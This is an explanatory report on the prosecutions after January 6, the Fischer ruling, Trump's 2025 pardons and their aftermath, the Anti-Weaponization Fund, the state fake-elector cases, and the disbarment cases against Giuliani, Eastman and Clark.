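The group's leaders had done little of the fighting themselves, so prosecutors argued that they had used other people as "tools." The judge, Timothy Kelly, allowed the argument after prosecutors showed him video of 22 such people alongside the defendants. Defence lawyers called the theory an invention. They said Trump had caused an unplanned riot and their clients were scapegoats who had not brought weapons. They also pointed out that Tarrio had been in regular contact with a Washington police lieutenant, which they argued would be strange if he were plotting sedition. That argument looked weaker in December 2024, when a judge convicted the lieutenant of tipping off Tarrio about a police investigation and lying about it.

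No witness described a specific plan to enter the building, and the prosecutor told the jury that people can form a conspiracy "with a wink and a nod." On May 4, 2023, after more than four months of trial, the jury convicted Tarrio, Ethan Nordean, Joseph Biggs and Zachary Rehl of seditious conspiracy. It acquitted Pezzola of that charge but convicted him of several other crimes. He had not known the other defendants before January 6 and testified that he acted alone.

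Kelly sentenced Tarrio to 22 years, the longest term anyone received over the attack. The sentence exceeded the maximum for seditious conspiracy because Tarrio had also been convicted of other felonies. Prosecutors had asked for 33 years and the defence for no more than 15, according to MPR News' *Ex-Proud Boys leader Enrique Tarrio sentenced to 22 years* (2023). Nordean got 18 years, Biggs 17, Rehl 15 and Pezzola 10.

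In all, prosecutors charged 18 people with seditious conspiracy. Juries convicted ten and acquitted four, and the other four pleaded guilty. The chief federal prosecutor in Washington said that no other event had produced as many convictions for seditious conspiracy (U.S. Department of Justice, *Court Sentences Two Oath Keepers Leaders on Seditious Conspiracy and Other Charges*). But according to Keppler's history, 17 Puerto Rican nationalists pleaded guilty or were found guilty after a campaign in which gunmen shot five members of the House in 1954.

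### *Fischer v. United States*

Defendants had argued from the start that prosecutors were applying the obstruction law too broadly, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court agreed. The case concerned Joseph Fischer, a former Pennsylvania police officer accused of pushing officers and urging others to charge.

Congress had passed the law in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, whose auditors had shredded documents. Its first part punishes anyone who corruptly alters, destroys or hides a record to keep it out of an official proceeding. The second part punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" the proceeding. Prosecutors argued that "otherwise" covered any other way of obstructing a proceeding, such as forcing Congress to flee. Fischer's lawyers said it covered only other ways of affecting evidence.

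Almost every trial judge in Washington who considered the question agreed with the prosecutors, but Carl Nichols, the judge in Fischer's case, did not. The Supreme Court sided with Nichols, 6 to 3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress would have had little reason to list specific kinds of tampering if the next line covered every kind of obstruction. He added that the broad reading could expose "activists and lobbyists alike to decades in prison."

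Barrett, joined by Sotomayor and Kagan, accused the majority of "textual backflips." Howe explained in *Justices rule for Jan. 6 defendant* that Barrett thought the word "corruptly" already protected lawful protesters. The disagreement did not simply follow party lines, since Jackson voted with the majority and a commentator in the conservative National Review thought the government had the better argument.

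Counts of the cases affected vary because they measure different things. Prosecutors had used the charge at least 355 times, but had often dropped it in plea deals. When the court ruled, about 259 people still faced the charge or had been convicted of it. Of these, 126 had cases pending, and prosecutors dropped the charge for about 119 of them. The other 133 had already been sentenced. Prosecutors agreed to let judges cancel about 65 of those convictions, and by January 2025 judges had shortened six sentences (U.S. Department of Justice). The first was that of Thomas Robertson, a former Virginia police officer, which judges cut from seven years to six.

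Garland stressed that no defendant had been charged with obstruction alone. That was true but understated the effect, because a plea deal could leave obstruction as a person's only conviction. Michetti had pleaded guilty only to obstruction and had served nine months. About 27 people were in prison with obstruction as their only felony, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court says prosecutors improperly charged hundreds of Jan. 6 rioters*. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) noted that prosecutors could in principle revive the charges they had dropped in such deals.

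*Fischer* corrected one charge and left the assault and trespass convictions alone.

### Were the trials and detentions fair?

Defendants repeatedly asked to be tried outside Washington, where about 92 percent of voters had chosen Biden in 2020 and many residents had lived through the attack and the curfew that followed. Judges refused every time. In 2024 an appeals court upheld one refusal, reasoning that a city's voting record does not show that its residents cannot be impartial, and that judges can question jurors individually to exclude those with fixed opinions.

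The low acquittal rate gives some support to the complaint that juries were biased. About one in six federal defendants who went to trial in 2022 won acquittal, according to the Pew Research Center, compared with about one in a hundred January 6 defendants who went to trial. No jury acquitted a January 6 defendant of every charge. But these defendants had often filmed themselves committing the crime, and judges sitting without juries, including Trump appointees, also convicted nearly everyone. One of the two people those judges acquitted, Matthew Martin, had plausibly claimed that the police let him in. Jury bias may have decided some close counts, but it probably did not produce many wrongful convictions.

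The complaint about pretrial detention is stronger in individual cases. Jessica Watkins had spent nearly two years in custody when the first jury acquitted her and two other Oath Keepers of seditious conspiracy. Mehta later sentenced her to eight and a half years for her other crimes, so her detention did not exceed her sentence, but a defendant acquitted of every charge would have spent that time in custody without being convicted of anything.

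Judges released most defendants before trial. In March 2021 an appeals court told them to distinguish people who had assaulted officers or planned the attack from those who had only gone inside. Defendants held in the Washington jail described harsh conditions. A judge held two jail officials in contempt for delays in handing over one defendant's medical records. Federal inspectors then found serious problems at the jail in November 2021, though mainly in a different building from the one that held the January 6 defendants.

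Many Republicans also argued that the government had been more lenient with people who rioted during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Federal prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, did drop many cases from those protests. Trevor McFadden, a judge Trump had appointed, said that prosecutors in Washington would have more credibility if they had pursued the city's 2020 rioters as seriously.

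In August 2021, the Associated Press examined more than 300 federal cases from the 2020 unrest. It found that more than 70 defendants had been sentenced, to an average of about 27 months, and that at least ten had received five years or more. These sentences disprove the claim that the rioters of 2020 escaped punishment. But the review doesn't show that they and the January 6 rioters were treated equally, since it leaves out people whom prosecutors never charged or whose cases they dropped.

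Defendants who claimed selective prosecution in court lost. Judge Nichols, who had ruled for Fischer on obstruction, found the Portland cases too different to support the claim, because those rioters had mostly attacked at night, were harder to identify, and had not been trying to stop the transfer of power.

### Did the prosecutions deter anyone?

Officials and supporters of the prosecutions often said the verdicts sent a message. Just Security's *The Government Was Right to Charge Seditious Conspiracy* argued this after the first Oath Keepers trial, but the claim was a prediction, and the evidence since then is mixed.

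The Oath Keepers nearly collapsed, shrinking from dozens of chapters to a handful by 2022, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups. The center counted 78 Proud Boys chapters in 2022, up from 43 in 2020. The Oath Keepers had depended heavily on Rhodes, while the Proud Boys' local chapters could carry on without Tarrio, and many turned to protesting at drag shows and school board meetings. Both groups also faced pressure beyond the arrests. Social media companies had banned them, and some Proud Boys chapters broke with Tarrio after Reuters revealed in January 2021 that he had once been a police informant.

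There is better evidence that fear of arrest kept ordinary supporters at home. In March 2023 Trump predicted his arrest in New York and told followers to "protest, take our nation back," but few came. On far-right forums, people warned one another that the protests might be a trap and mentioned what had happened to the January 6 defendants.

Their opinions had not softened to the same extent. In University of Chicago surveys, the share of adults who thought force would be justified to return Trump to the presidency rose from 4.5 percent in April 2023 to 7 percent that June, after federal prosecutors charged him over the classified documents. The joint session of January 6, 2025 passed peacefully, but Trump had won the election, so the calm was not evidence that the prosecutions had deterred his supporters.

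## The 2025 pardons, the erased convictions and the attempt to pay defendants

On January 20, 2025, hours after he took office, Trump ended the federal prosecutions of the people who had attacked the Capitol and pardoned nearly all of them. Eight days earlier, Vice President-elect JD Vance had said that people who committed violence on January 6 "obviously" should not get pardons. In the 19 months after the pardons, Trump's Justice Department got judges to erase convictions he had left in place and tried to create a $1.8 billion fund that could have paid the defendants.

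### Proclamation 10887

The Federal Register's *Granting Pardons and Commutation of Sentences for Certain Offenses* (2025) prints the proclamation, which has three operative parts:

1. Trump commuted the sentences of 14 named people to the time they had already served. Nine came from the Oath Keepers cases and five from the Proud Boys cases.
2. He gave "a full, complete and unconditional pardon" to everyone else convicted of offences related to events at or near the Capitol on January 6.
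3. He told the attorney general to seek dismissal with prejudice of all pending indictments over the attack.

At the signing, Trump said only that the commuted cases needed more research. The list of 14 commutations does not match the seriousness of the crimes. According to *Full list of January 6 prisoners released by Trump* (Rahman, 2025), it includes Kenneth Harrelson, Thomas Caldwell and Jessica Watkins, whom a jury had acquitted of seditious conspiracy. Tarrio, who had the longest sentence of anyone, is not on the list, so he received a full pardon. So did Dempsey, who was serving 20 years for attacking police officers, and three Oath Keepers who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy.

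The order to dismiss pending cases affected roughly 450 of them, according to ABC News. Going by the Justice Department's totals from that month, only about 313 defendants had not been convicted. ABC's figure probably also includes the roughly 170 people who were waiting to be sentenced.

Trump did not pardon people whom prosecutors had never charged. The second part of the proclamation applies only to people already convicted, and the third only to indictments already pending. Prosecutors could legally have charged others until January 2026, when the five-year limit for most of the crimes ran out, but in practice the Justice Department lost interest in finding them. Commentators sometimes assume that the pardon covered everyone. In Wittes, Pompilio and Patja's *The Jan. 6 Pardonee Crime Wave with Katherine Pompilio* (2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, the host describes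 all of the estimated 10,000 participants as subject to it.

### The reasons Trump gave

Trump wrote that he was ending "a grave national injustice" and beginning "a process of national reconciliation." He had long called the prisoners patriots and hostages and said the courts had treated them unfairly. Some defendants had reasonable complaints, especially about long detention before trial. These complaints were a reason to review cases individually, but Trump reviewed almost none that way.

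A person seeking a pardon ordinarily waits at least five years and then files a sworn petition with three character references, according to Pompilio's *The Jan. 6 Pardons* (2026). The Justice Department's pardon attorney interviews neighbours and employers and may ask victims for their views before sending the president a recommendation. A president can skip this process, and Trump did, so no official assessed whether any of the people convicted of violence were still dangerous. After the pardons, people who wanted a certificate had to email their name and case number and allow ten business days, according to the Justice Department's *President Trump’s Proclamation Granting Pardons and Commutations of Sentences* (2025).

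A critic quoted in SAN's *The new rules of clemency* complained that Trump had based the pardon on an event instead of on what each person did. Pardoning a whole group has respectable precedents. On his first full day in office in 1977, Jimmy Carter pardoned men who had evaded the Vietnam draft, but he excluded offences involving force or violence. Trump could have made the same exclusion using the charges already in the court files.

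### Why no court could stop him

The Supreme Court wrote in 1866 that Congress cannot limit the president's pardon power, and in *Trump v. United States* the majority used pardons as an example of a decision that courts cannot examine. Police officers injured by the rioters could not sue to stop the pardons, because under long-standing precedent a private person has no legal stake in whether the government punishes somebody else.

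Prosecutors needed a judge's permission to drop the cases that were still pending. Judges in Washington granted the requests, but several objected in writing. Chutkan wrote that no pardon could change the "tragic truth" of what had happened. Judge Beryl Howell rejected both of Trump's stated reasons. She wrote that there had been no national injustice, and that glorifying "sore losers" who had disrupted Congress would not reconcile anyone.

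Howell and Chutkan also refused to dismiss cases with prejudice, which in theory left prosecutors free to bring the charges again. But Trump controlled the Justice Department until January 2029, and the time limit for most of the charges expired three years before that.

Mehta tried to keep some control over the people whose sentences Trump had only commuted. Four days after the proclamation, he barred Rhodes and seven other Oath Keepers from entering Washington without his permission, assuming they still had to serve the court supervision that follows a prison term. The Justice Department objected that Trump had ended the supervision too, and Mehta withdrew the order within days.

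### Which crimes were "related" to January 6?

Courts also had to decide whether the clemency covered defendants' other crimes, as some defendants claimed. NPR (2025) identified dozens of defendants with earlier convictions or other pending charges, and the proclamation left those in place. Gun cases were harder to classify because the FBI had sometimes found weapons that suspects could not lawfully own while searching their homes for evidence about the attack.

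The leading case concerned Dan Wilson of Kentucky, who had pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge over January 6 and to gun offences. Agents had found six firearms and thousands of rounds of ammunition in his home in 2022. The Justice Department at first said that Trump's pardon did not cover the gun offences. In February 2025 it reversed its position, telling the court that it had received "further clarity" about what the president intended. Judge Dabney Friedrich, a Trump appointee, ruled that the pardon did not cover the gun offences.

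On April 2, 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 against letting Wilson stay out of prison while he appealed. The majority read the proclamation as limited to crimes connected with a particular place and day. Wilson's side argued that the gun charges were related to January 6 because agents would never have entered his house without the January 6 investigation. They also argued that judges should accept the president's interpretation of his own pardon.

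That reading would excuse anything that agents happened to find in a search, and the department itself did not accept this when a search turned up suspected child sexual abuse images. The majority's reading fits the words better. Wilson stayed in prison under it for only a few months, because in November 2025 Trump gave him a second pardon that covered the guns. Trump also pardoned his own lawyers and the alternative electors that month.

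Edward Kelley of Tennessee had less success arguing that his pardon covered a later crime. He had fought with police at the Capitol, which the pardon covered, and later plotted to kill the FBI agents who had investigated him. A judge in Tennessee ruled that the pardon did not cover the plot, and in July 2025 sentenced him to life in prison. The Justice Department had opposed Kelley's argument, and Trump has not intervened.

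The proclamation's limit on who it covered matters more in the case of Brian Cole Jr., whom the FBI arrested in December 2025 on charges of planting pipe bombs near the two parties' headquarters the night before the attack. His lawyers have argued that Trump's clemency protects him, but on January 20, 2025, Cole had no conviction to pardon and no indictment to dismiss.

### Getting restitution back

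Many defendants had paid restitution towards repairs at the Capitol, typically $500 for a misdemeanour and $2,000 for a felony. Some asked for it back after the pardons. The Supreme Court ruled in 1877 that a pardon does not entitle anyone to money already in the Treasury. But in 2017 it held that a government must refund such payments when a court cancels the conviction.

The result depended on whether a defendant's appeal was still pending in January 2025. If it was, the conviction could be vacated, because the pardon had made the appeal moot. On that basis, a judge found in August 2025 that one such defendant, Yvonne St. Cyr, was entitled to a refund of a little over $2,000. Defendants who had pleaded guilty and never appealed were pardoned but had no claim to a refund, which favoured people who had contested their guilt over those who had admitted it.

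### Erasing the remaining convictions

Rhodes and the others on the list of 14 remained felons after their release. Trump pardoned Caldwell separately in March 2025. In April 2026, the US attorney's office in Washington moved to vacate the convictions in the Oath Keepers and Proud Boys conspiracy cases so that it could drop the charges. The defendants were still appealing those convictions.

Prosecutors wrote, without elaborating, that continuing the appeals was not in the "public interest," according to ABC News' *Judge 'reluctantly' grants DOJ motion to dismiss final prosecution* (2026). The judge in the Proud Boys case granted the dismissal in July, and Mehta dismissed the case against the eight remaining Oath Keepers on August 4.

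Mehta objected to the request mainly because the department had not claimed that anything was wrong with the convictions. Trump had called the prosecutions an abuse of power, but Mehta pointed out that Trump's own prosecutors admitted no misconduct and did not argue that the evidence was too weak or the trials unfair. The only legal error Mehta could think of concerned the obstruction charges, which the Supreme Court had narrowed in *Fischer*. That ruling did not affect the seditious conspiracy convictions, so it could not explain dropping them. In his view, the government was asking him to absolve the defendants "of crimes against the United States itself," ABC News reported.

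Mehta granted the motion because the rule on dismissals gives judges very little room to refuse. Appeals courts have held that the main purpose of requiring a judge's permission is to protect defendants from prosecutors who drop charges and then bring them again. The requirement does not let a judge insist on a prosecution the executive branch no longer wants. If Mehta had refused, he would also have had no practical way to force the Justice Department to defend the convictions on appeal.

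"The court cannot write a different ending," Mehta wrote. A lawyer who had represented Rhodes at trial thought Mehta should have kept his personal opinions out of the ruling. Commenting at such length is open to question when a judge has no discretion, but the department had given almost no reasons, and Mehta's opinion put the missing reasons on record. Johnson (2026), in *Judge reluctantly dismisses case against Oath Keepers militia group*, reported that former prosecutors were also warning about the danger of denying the day's violence.

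The dismissals left defendants whom Trump had treated less generously in 2025 better off legally than most of those he had pardoned. Rhodes no longer has a conviction, while a person who pleaded guilty to parading in the Capitol and received a pardon still does. A future administration would struggle to revive the conspiracy cases because the time limit for new charges has passed.

### Later arrests of clemency recipients

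Critics of the pardons have tried to count the recipients who have been in trouble with the law for something other than January 6, but their totals differ widely.

CREW's *At least 10 pardoned insurrectionists face other criminal charges* was an early attempt at a count. Later counts include Wendling's *The Jan 6th Rioters Who Were Pardoned by Trump* (Byline Times, 2026) and Pompilio's study for Lawfare, which is the largest.

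| Who counted | When | People |
|---|---|---|
| CREW | First count, 2025 | 10 |
| CREW | December 2025 | 33 |
| House Judiciary Committee Democrats | January 2026 | 33 |
| The New York Times editorial board | March 2026 | 39 |
| Byline Times | May 2026 | 78 |
| CREW | June 2026 | 40 |
| Lawfare | June 2026 | 97 |

The House Democrats and The New York Times both drew on CREW's work, which explains why their numbers are so close to CREW's and means the seven estimates are not all independent. Byline Times and Lawfare searched more widely and found at least twice as many people.

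Pompilio started with the list of nearly 1,600 people whom the Justice Department had prosecuted. She searched for each of them in news reports, social media and court records, and sometimes called county clerks. Nobody monitors people after a pardon, and local court files seldom mention January 6. Common names produced many false matches, which she checked partly by comparing police photographs. She left out traffic tickets but included drunk driving.

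Of her 97 people, she counted 41 with charges or convictions for violent crimes, 14 for sex crimes, 28 for gun crimes and 51 for other crimes, with some people in more than one category. At least 20 had been charged with drunk or drugged driving or with public intoxication.

Pompilio's total includes anyone arrested for, charged with or convicted of a separate crime since January 6, 2021, and many of the alleged offences came before the pardons. She said in the podcast with Wittes and colleagues that most of the gun cases arose from the FBI's original searches. Political Wire's headline *At Least 97 Capitol Rioters Accused of New Crimes* (2026) is accurate only if "new" means after the riot.

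Pompilio found five people who were arrested over conduct that occurred when they would have been in custody without Trump's decision. This number is much smaller, but it matters more for judging that decision. One of the five, Andrew Paul Johnson, received a life sentence for molesting children, and some of the abuse took place after his release. Zachary Alam was convicted of burglary and grand larceny a few months after his release. Tarrio is also among the five, although prosecutors declined to charge him after his arrest for simple assault.

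Pompilio's count amounts to about 6 percent of the people who received clemency, which is low for people with criminal cases. The US Sentencing Commission found in 2016 that about half of federal offenders released in 2005 had been arrested again within eight years. The comparison is rough, because the commission used complete police records while Pompilio had to search by hand, and many January 6 defendants had no earlier record. Her count therefore doesn't show that the pardons caused a crime wave. The stronger criticism is that five people, at least two of whom committed serious crimes, were free because of a decision nobody had checked for risk.

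### The Babbitt settlement and the defendants' claims

In May 2025 the government agreed to pay just under $5 million to the family of Ashli Babbitt, who had sued for $30 million. Federal prosecutors had declined to charge the officer who shot her, and the Capitol Police had cleared him. The department's chief said he was extremely disappointed by the settlement.

A person who believes federal employees caused an injury can file a claim with the agency responsible, and the Justice Department can settle it. The Treasury pays most such settlements from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for claims against the government, so Congress did not need to hold a new vote.

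Tarrio and his four co-defendants soon tried to use the same system. In June 2025 they sued for $100 million, saying that the government had prosecuted them for their politics. Such suits would ordinarily be hard to win because prosecutors have broad immunity and juries had convicted all five men, but the government can choose to pay if it agrees with the plaintiffs.

### The Anti-Weaponization Fund

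The largest attempt to pay Trump's allies began in January 2026, when Trump sued the Internal Revenue Service and the Treasury for $10 billion over the leak of his tax returns. He controlled both agencies, as well as the Justice Department, which had to defend them. The two sides settled in May.

As part of the settlement, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general and Trump's former defence lawyer, signed an order on May 18 creating a $1.776 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund". It was meant for people who said the government had prosecuted them unjustly. A separate order protected Trump and members of his family from claims over past tax returns.

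At a Senate hearing, Blanche would not rule out payments to people who had assaulted police officers. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked him about Johnson, who, according to police, had promised his victims money from a January 6 payout if they kept quiet.

Republican senators then held up an immigration funding bill until Blanche said the fund would not go forward, according to Tucker's *Trump vows to restore his ‘Anti-Weaponization Fund’* (2026). Trump kept defending the idea. In early June, he did not rule out paying January 6 rioters, according to ABC News' *Trump won't rule out payments to Jan. 6 rioters* (2026).

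Judges disagreed about whether to believe Blanche's statement that the fund was dead. One in Washington refused to block it, reasoning that he had to "take the government at its word," according to Law360's *DC Judge Will Take Gov't 'At Its Word' Trump's Fund Is Dead*. He also warned the department not to "play possum" with the court, CBS News' *Judge declines to halt "anti-weaponization fund" since Blanche says it's dead* reported. On June 12, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia extended an order blocking the fund and told the government that the issue was "not moot," according to Roll Call's *Court extends block on 'anti-weaponization' fund* (2026).

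On July 13 a third judge, Kathleen Williams, who had handled Trump's tax lawsuit, declared the settlement itself void. She found that the parties had misused the case to give a court's legitimacy to a deal that granted immunity to people connected with Trump. She also referred one of Trump's lawyers to the Florida bar for possible discipline, according to JURIST's *$1.8 bln fund for Trump allies rescinded as underlying settlement remains unchanged* (2026).

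Two Republican senators, John Cornyn of Texas and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, applied the decisive pressure. Trump had nominated Blanche to become attorney general permanently, and the Judiciary Committee could not approve him without their votes. Tillis called the fund a "payout pot for punks," and both senators wanted its end confirmed in writing. On Friday, July 31, Trump called the fund "dead." The next day he threatened to revive it if the senators voted against Blanche.

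Blanche gave in on Sunday, August 2, and issued a formal order rescinding the fund. He wrote that nobody had been appointed to run it and that it had paid no claims. Cornyn and Tillis said they were satisfied. On August 4, the day Mehta dismissed the Oath Keepers case, the committee approved Blanche by 12 to 10.

### Could the government still pay?

Blanche's order is weaker than it sounds because another attorney general could order a new fund, a possibility some legal experts raised in Michigan Public's *Senate Judiciary Committee advances Blanche nomination, setting up a final vote* (2026). The court order in Virginia is a better safeguard while it lasts. On September 18 the Justice Department asked Brinkema to throw out the lawsuit behind it, arguing that no fund existed. AP's *Judge isn’t swayed by government’s claims* reported that she replied that the issues were "still alive and kicking."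 She noted that Trump and other officials kept contradicting Blanche's assurances. She did not rule that day, and her block stayed in force.

The plaintiffs in that case include a fired prosecutor and the city of New Haven. A magistrate judge ordered the administration to give the plaintiffs documents with the names of the people who designed the fund, according to Law360's *DOJ Ordered To Turn Over 'Weaponization' Fund Discovery*.

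The Justice Department can still settle claims one at a time, as it did with Babbitt's family. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, raised this objection (Jalonick and Durkin Richer, *‘There is no Fund’*, 2026). By June, many defendants had already turned to other legal routes (ABC News, *'They should be reimbursed'*, 2026). Individual settlements would attract less attention than a single fund, and each would need little more than agreement between a defendant and the department.

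A law could block payments made this way, and Democrats in the incoming Congress are considering bills to keep public money from people who received the pardons. Trump would almost certainly veto such a bill, and Democrats won't have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him. They might have a better chance if they attached a ban to a spending bill that Trump needs, which is roughly how Republican senators got their way in 2026.

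### Why the money met resistance when the pardons did not

Public opinion explains only part of the difference. The pardons of violent offenders were also deeply unpopular, and several Republican senators, including Tillis, criticised them in January 2025, but Congress did not pursue the matter.

Some of the anger at the fund was about Trump's finances and had little to do with January 6. Concern about spending taxpayers' money does not by itself explain the senators' objections, because the Babbitt settlement of nearly $5 million went ahead despite complaints. The fund was more than 350 times larger and came with tax protection for the president's family. A CNN poll that summer found that 64 percent of adults thought Trump had gone too far in pursuing his business interests while in office.

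Timing also mattered. Trump issued the pardons on his first day back in office, when he had just won an election and few Republicans wanted to quarrel with him. By the summer of 2026 his approval rating was 34 percent in the same poll, and Republican senators worried that the fund would give Democrats an easy issue in the midterms. Cornyn and Tillis no longer had to fear Trump's opposition in a primary, because Cornyn had already lost his and Tillis was retiring after Trump threatened to back a challenger.

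But the biggest difference was probably how much remained to be done. Trump completed the pardons with a signature, and prisons began releasing people that night. Senators could have voted down his nominees in protest, but this would not have put anyone back in prison. The fund still needed commissioners, a claims process and a transfer of money when the opposition began. Its opponents had more than two months to stop it by going to court and withholding votes that Trump wanted.

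## State prosecutions, professional discipline and civil suits

Trump could not use a pardon to end state prosecutions, disciplinary cases against lawyers or private suits for damages. Even so, four of the five state prosecutions over the alternative electors had collapsed by August 2026, and the main suits against Trump have never reached trial. Lawyers who promoted his claims fared worse, with Rudy Giuliani and John Eastman both losing their licences.

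### Was signing the certificates a crime?

State forgery laws generally punish making or filing a false document to defraud. In five of the seven states where Trump's would-be electors met, they signed certificates that falsely described them as "duly elected and qualified." In Pennsylvania and New Mexico, the signers added that their votes should count only if Trump's side won its challenges, and neither state brought charges.

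Defenders of the electors cite Hawaii in 1960. The state had certified Richard Nixon as the winner, but Democratic electors signed certificates for John F. Kennedy while a recount was under way. Kennedy won the recount and Congress counted his electors' votes. The comparison is imperfect because the recounts of 2020 were over by December 14. But it helps explain why intent was so hard to prove, since a person could sign such a certificate as a precaution.

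| State | Charged | Defendants | What ended the case | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | July 2023 | 16 | Judge found too little evidence of intent | Dismissed September 2025 |
| Georgia | August 2023 | 19 | Courts disqualified the prosecutor, and her replacement dropped the case | Dismissed November 2025 |
| Nevada | December 2023 | 6 | Judge found too little evidence of intent | Dismissed August 2026, with an appeal planned |
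| Arizona | April 2024 | 18 | Prosecutors had not shown the grand jury a relevant law | Dismissed August 2026, but prosecutors may refile |
| Wisconsin | June 2024 | 3 | Nothing so far | Defendants pleaded not guilty in June 2026 |

### How four of the five cases failed

Fani Willis, the district attorney in Fulton County, Georgia, brought the broadest case. She charged Trump and 18 others under the state's racketeering law, which lets prosecutors treat many acts by different people as one criminal enterprise. Four of the defendants soon pleaded guilty, including the lawyers Kenneth Chesebro, who was behind the elector plan, and Sidney Powell, who had promoted the fraud claims.

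In January 2024 one of the defendants revealed that Willis had been in a relationship with Nathan Wade, the lawyer she had hired to run the case. The trial judge found no actual conflict of interest but said that one of them had to leave the case, and Wade resigned. That December an appeals court ruled that his resignation was not enough and disqualified Willis. Pete Skandalakis, the head of the state's council of prosecutors, could not find anyone else to take the case, so he took it himself and dropped it on November 26, 2025. He wrote that the alleged plot was a matter for federal prosecutors, that trying a sitting president would take years, and that separate trials for the other 14 remaining defendants would make little sense.

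Willis's relationship had no bearing on the evidence against Trump, but the dispute over it took up nearly two years, and Trump won the presidency again in that time.

In Michigan, Attorney General Dana Nessel charged the 16 signers and later dropped the charges against one who cooperated. The judge deciding whether the other 15 should stand trial ruled that prosecutors had not shown that the signers meant to defraud anyone. She thought they sincerely believed something had gone wrong with the election.

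A dispute over where to hold the trial delayed Nevada's case for two years. The electors had signed their certificate in Carson City, the capital, but Attorney General Aaron Ford charged them in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas and leans Democratic. Judge Mary Kay Holthus dismissed the charges in June 2024 because she thought he had picked the wrong county. The state supreme court disagreed and revived the case in November 2025.

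The case then returned to Holthus, who dismissed it again on August 13, 2026, this time over the evidence. ABC News' *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate* (2026) reports that she also faulted prosecutors for withholding evidence in the defendants' favor from the grand jury. The electors had broadcast their ceremony online and called it "political theater." Holthus reasoned that people who announce what they are doing are less likely to be committing fraud.

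That argument is fair for the ceremony but less so for the certificate, which the electors sent to Washington without the condition that the Pennsylvania signers had put in theirs. The argument also would not have helped Michigan's electors much, because they met privately in the basement of their party's headquarters and signed a paper saying they had gathered in the state Capitol.

Arizona's case failed because of a mistake by prosecutors. The grand jury indicted 18 people, including the 11 signers, Giuliani, Eastman and Mark Meadows. Defence lawyers complained that prosecutors had not given the jurors the text of the 1887 Electoral Count Act, which the lawyers said allowed what the electors had done. In May 2025 a judge agreed that the jurors should have seen it and sent the case back to the grand jury. The act did tell Congress how to choose between competing slates, but that is weak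 evidence that anyone was free to create one.

Attorney General Kris Mayes appealed for a year and lost. Facing a deadline to start again, she asked in June 2026 to drop the case so she could take it to a new grand jury later (ABC News, *Arizona prosecutors dismissing fake elector case but vow to seek new indictment*, 2026). A judge granted the dismissal in August and left her free to refile, according to Fischer's *Arizona's fake electors case dropped* (2026). Gomez noted in *Mayes will go back to the grand jury* (2026) that a new indictment would also depend on the November election, since the Republicans running against Mayes were unlikely to pursue it.

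Wisconsin's attorney general, Josh Kaul, charged the organisers but not the signers. Chesebro, the former judge James Troupis and the Trump campaign aide Mike Roman face 11 felony forgery charges, according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Former Trump attorneys, aide plead not guilty in Wisconsin fake elector case* (2026). Ten of the charges accuse them of deceiving the state's ten Republican electors about how the certificates would be used. These charges may be easier to prove than those in Michigan and Nevada because Chesebro explained his plan in memos and emails, whereas the signers charged in those states could say they had trusted the lawyers.

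All five prosecutors were elected Democrats, and the defendants have called the cases political. A more practical criticism is that the prosecutors were slow. The signers met openly in most states, and copies of the certificates were public by early 2021, but the first charges came 31 months after the signing. Lawyers in the Michigan and Georgia cases were still arguing over preliminary questions when Trump returned to office.

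### The November 2025 pardons

On November 7, 2025, Trump signed a pardon for people involved in the elector plan and other efforts to challenge the 2020 result. It named 77 people, including Giuliani, Eastman, Meadows, Chesebro, Powell and many of the electors, and expressly excluded Trump.

The pardon was mostly symbolic. Federal prosecutors had charged none of the best-known recipients over the plan, and Trump's Justice Department was not going to. The five-year limit for most possible federal charges would run out two months later. At most, the pardon removed a small risk that a later administration would find a charge with a longer time limit. It did not stop the state prosecutions in Nevada, Arizona or Wisconsin.

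The pardon will make it harder for some recipients to refuse to answer questions when the new Congress calls them. Witnesses may refuse only if their answers could expose them to prosecution, and pardoned people with no state charges to fear no longer face that risk.

### Discipline of the lawyers

A lawyer needs a licence from each state where he practises, and that state's courts can take it away. A New York court suspended Giuliani in June 2021, while Trump's allies were still demanding new audits of the vote. It disbarred him in July 2024 for repeatedly and deliberately making false statements about the election to courts, lawmakers and the public. Washington, D.C. disbarred him that September. New York lets disbarred lawyers apply to return after seven years.

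Eastman had more chances to defend himself. In January 2023 the California bar filed 11 charges against him, which led to a 35-day trial, according to *Former Trump Attorney John Eastman Disbarred in California*, a timeline by States United, the group that made the original complaint. In March 2024 the trial judge found him culpable on ten of them and recommended disbarment, and he could not practise in California after that. A review panel upheld the findings in 2025.

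The California Supreme Court disbarred John Eastman on April 15, 2026, five months after his pardon. The State Bar of California's chief trial counsel said Eastman had made false claims "to mislead courts, public officials, and the American public." Eastman argues that the First Amendment protected his advice. Daily Journal's *John Eastman to appeal state Supreme Court's disbarment decision* (2026) reported that he said he would appeal, which means asking the US Supreme Court to take the case.

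The First Amendment argument is stronger for the legal theory itself than for false statements of fact, because lawyers must be free to propose unpopular readings of the Constitution. Eastman himself had expected his plan for Pence to fail in court.

The disciplinary case against Jeffrey Clark is still open and has met the most resistance from the federal government. In December 2020 Clark, then a senior Justice Department official, drafted a letter telling Georgia's leaders that the department had "significant concerns" about the election and urging them to consider a different slate of electors. His superiors told him the claim was untrue and refused to sign. In July 2025 a disciplinary board in Washington recommended disbarring him, and the city's highest court will make the final decision.

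Clark argues that a local bar should not punish a draft letter that never left the department. His argument has some merit, because officials need to be able to suggest bad ideas in private. But the board objected to his attempt to have the department state something he had been told was false, and the letter went unsent only because others stopped him.

In 2026 the Justice Department sued to halt the case. Attorneys general from 20 states called the suit an "unprecedented effort" that would put federal lawyers beyond the reach of local discipline, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*. *Blanche Is Targeting the D.C. Bar to Remove Ethical Guardrails* (Cummings, 2026) describes the suit as part of a wider campaign against the Washington bar. If the department wins, its lawyers will have less reason to refuse if they are asked for another such letter.

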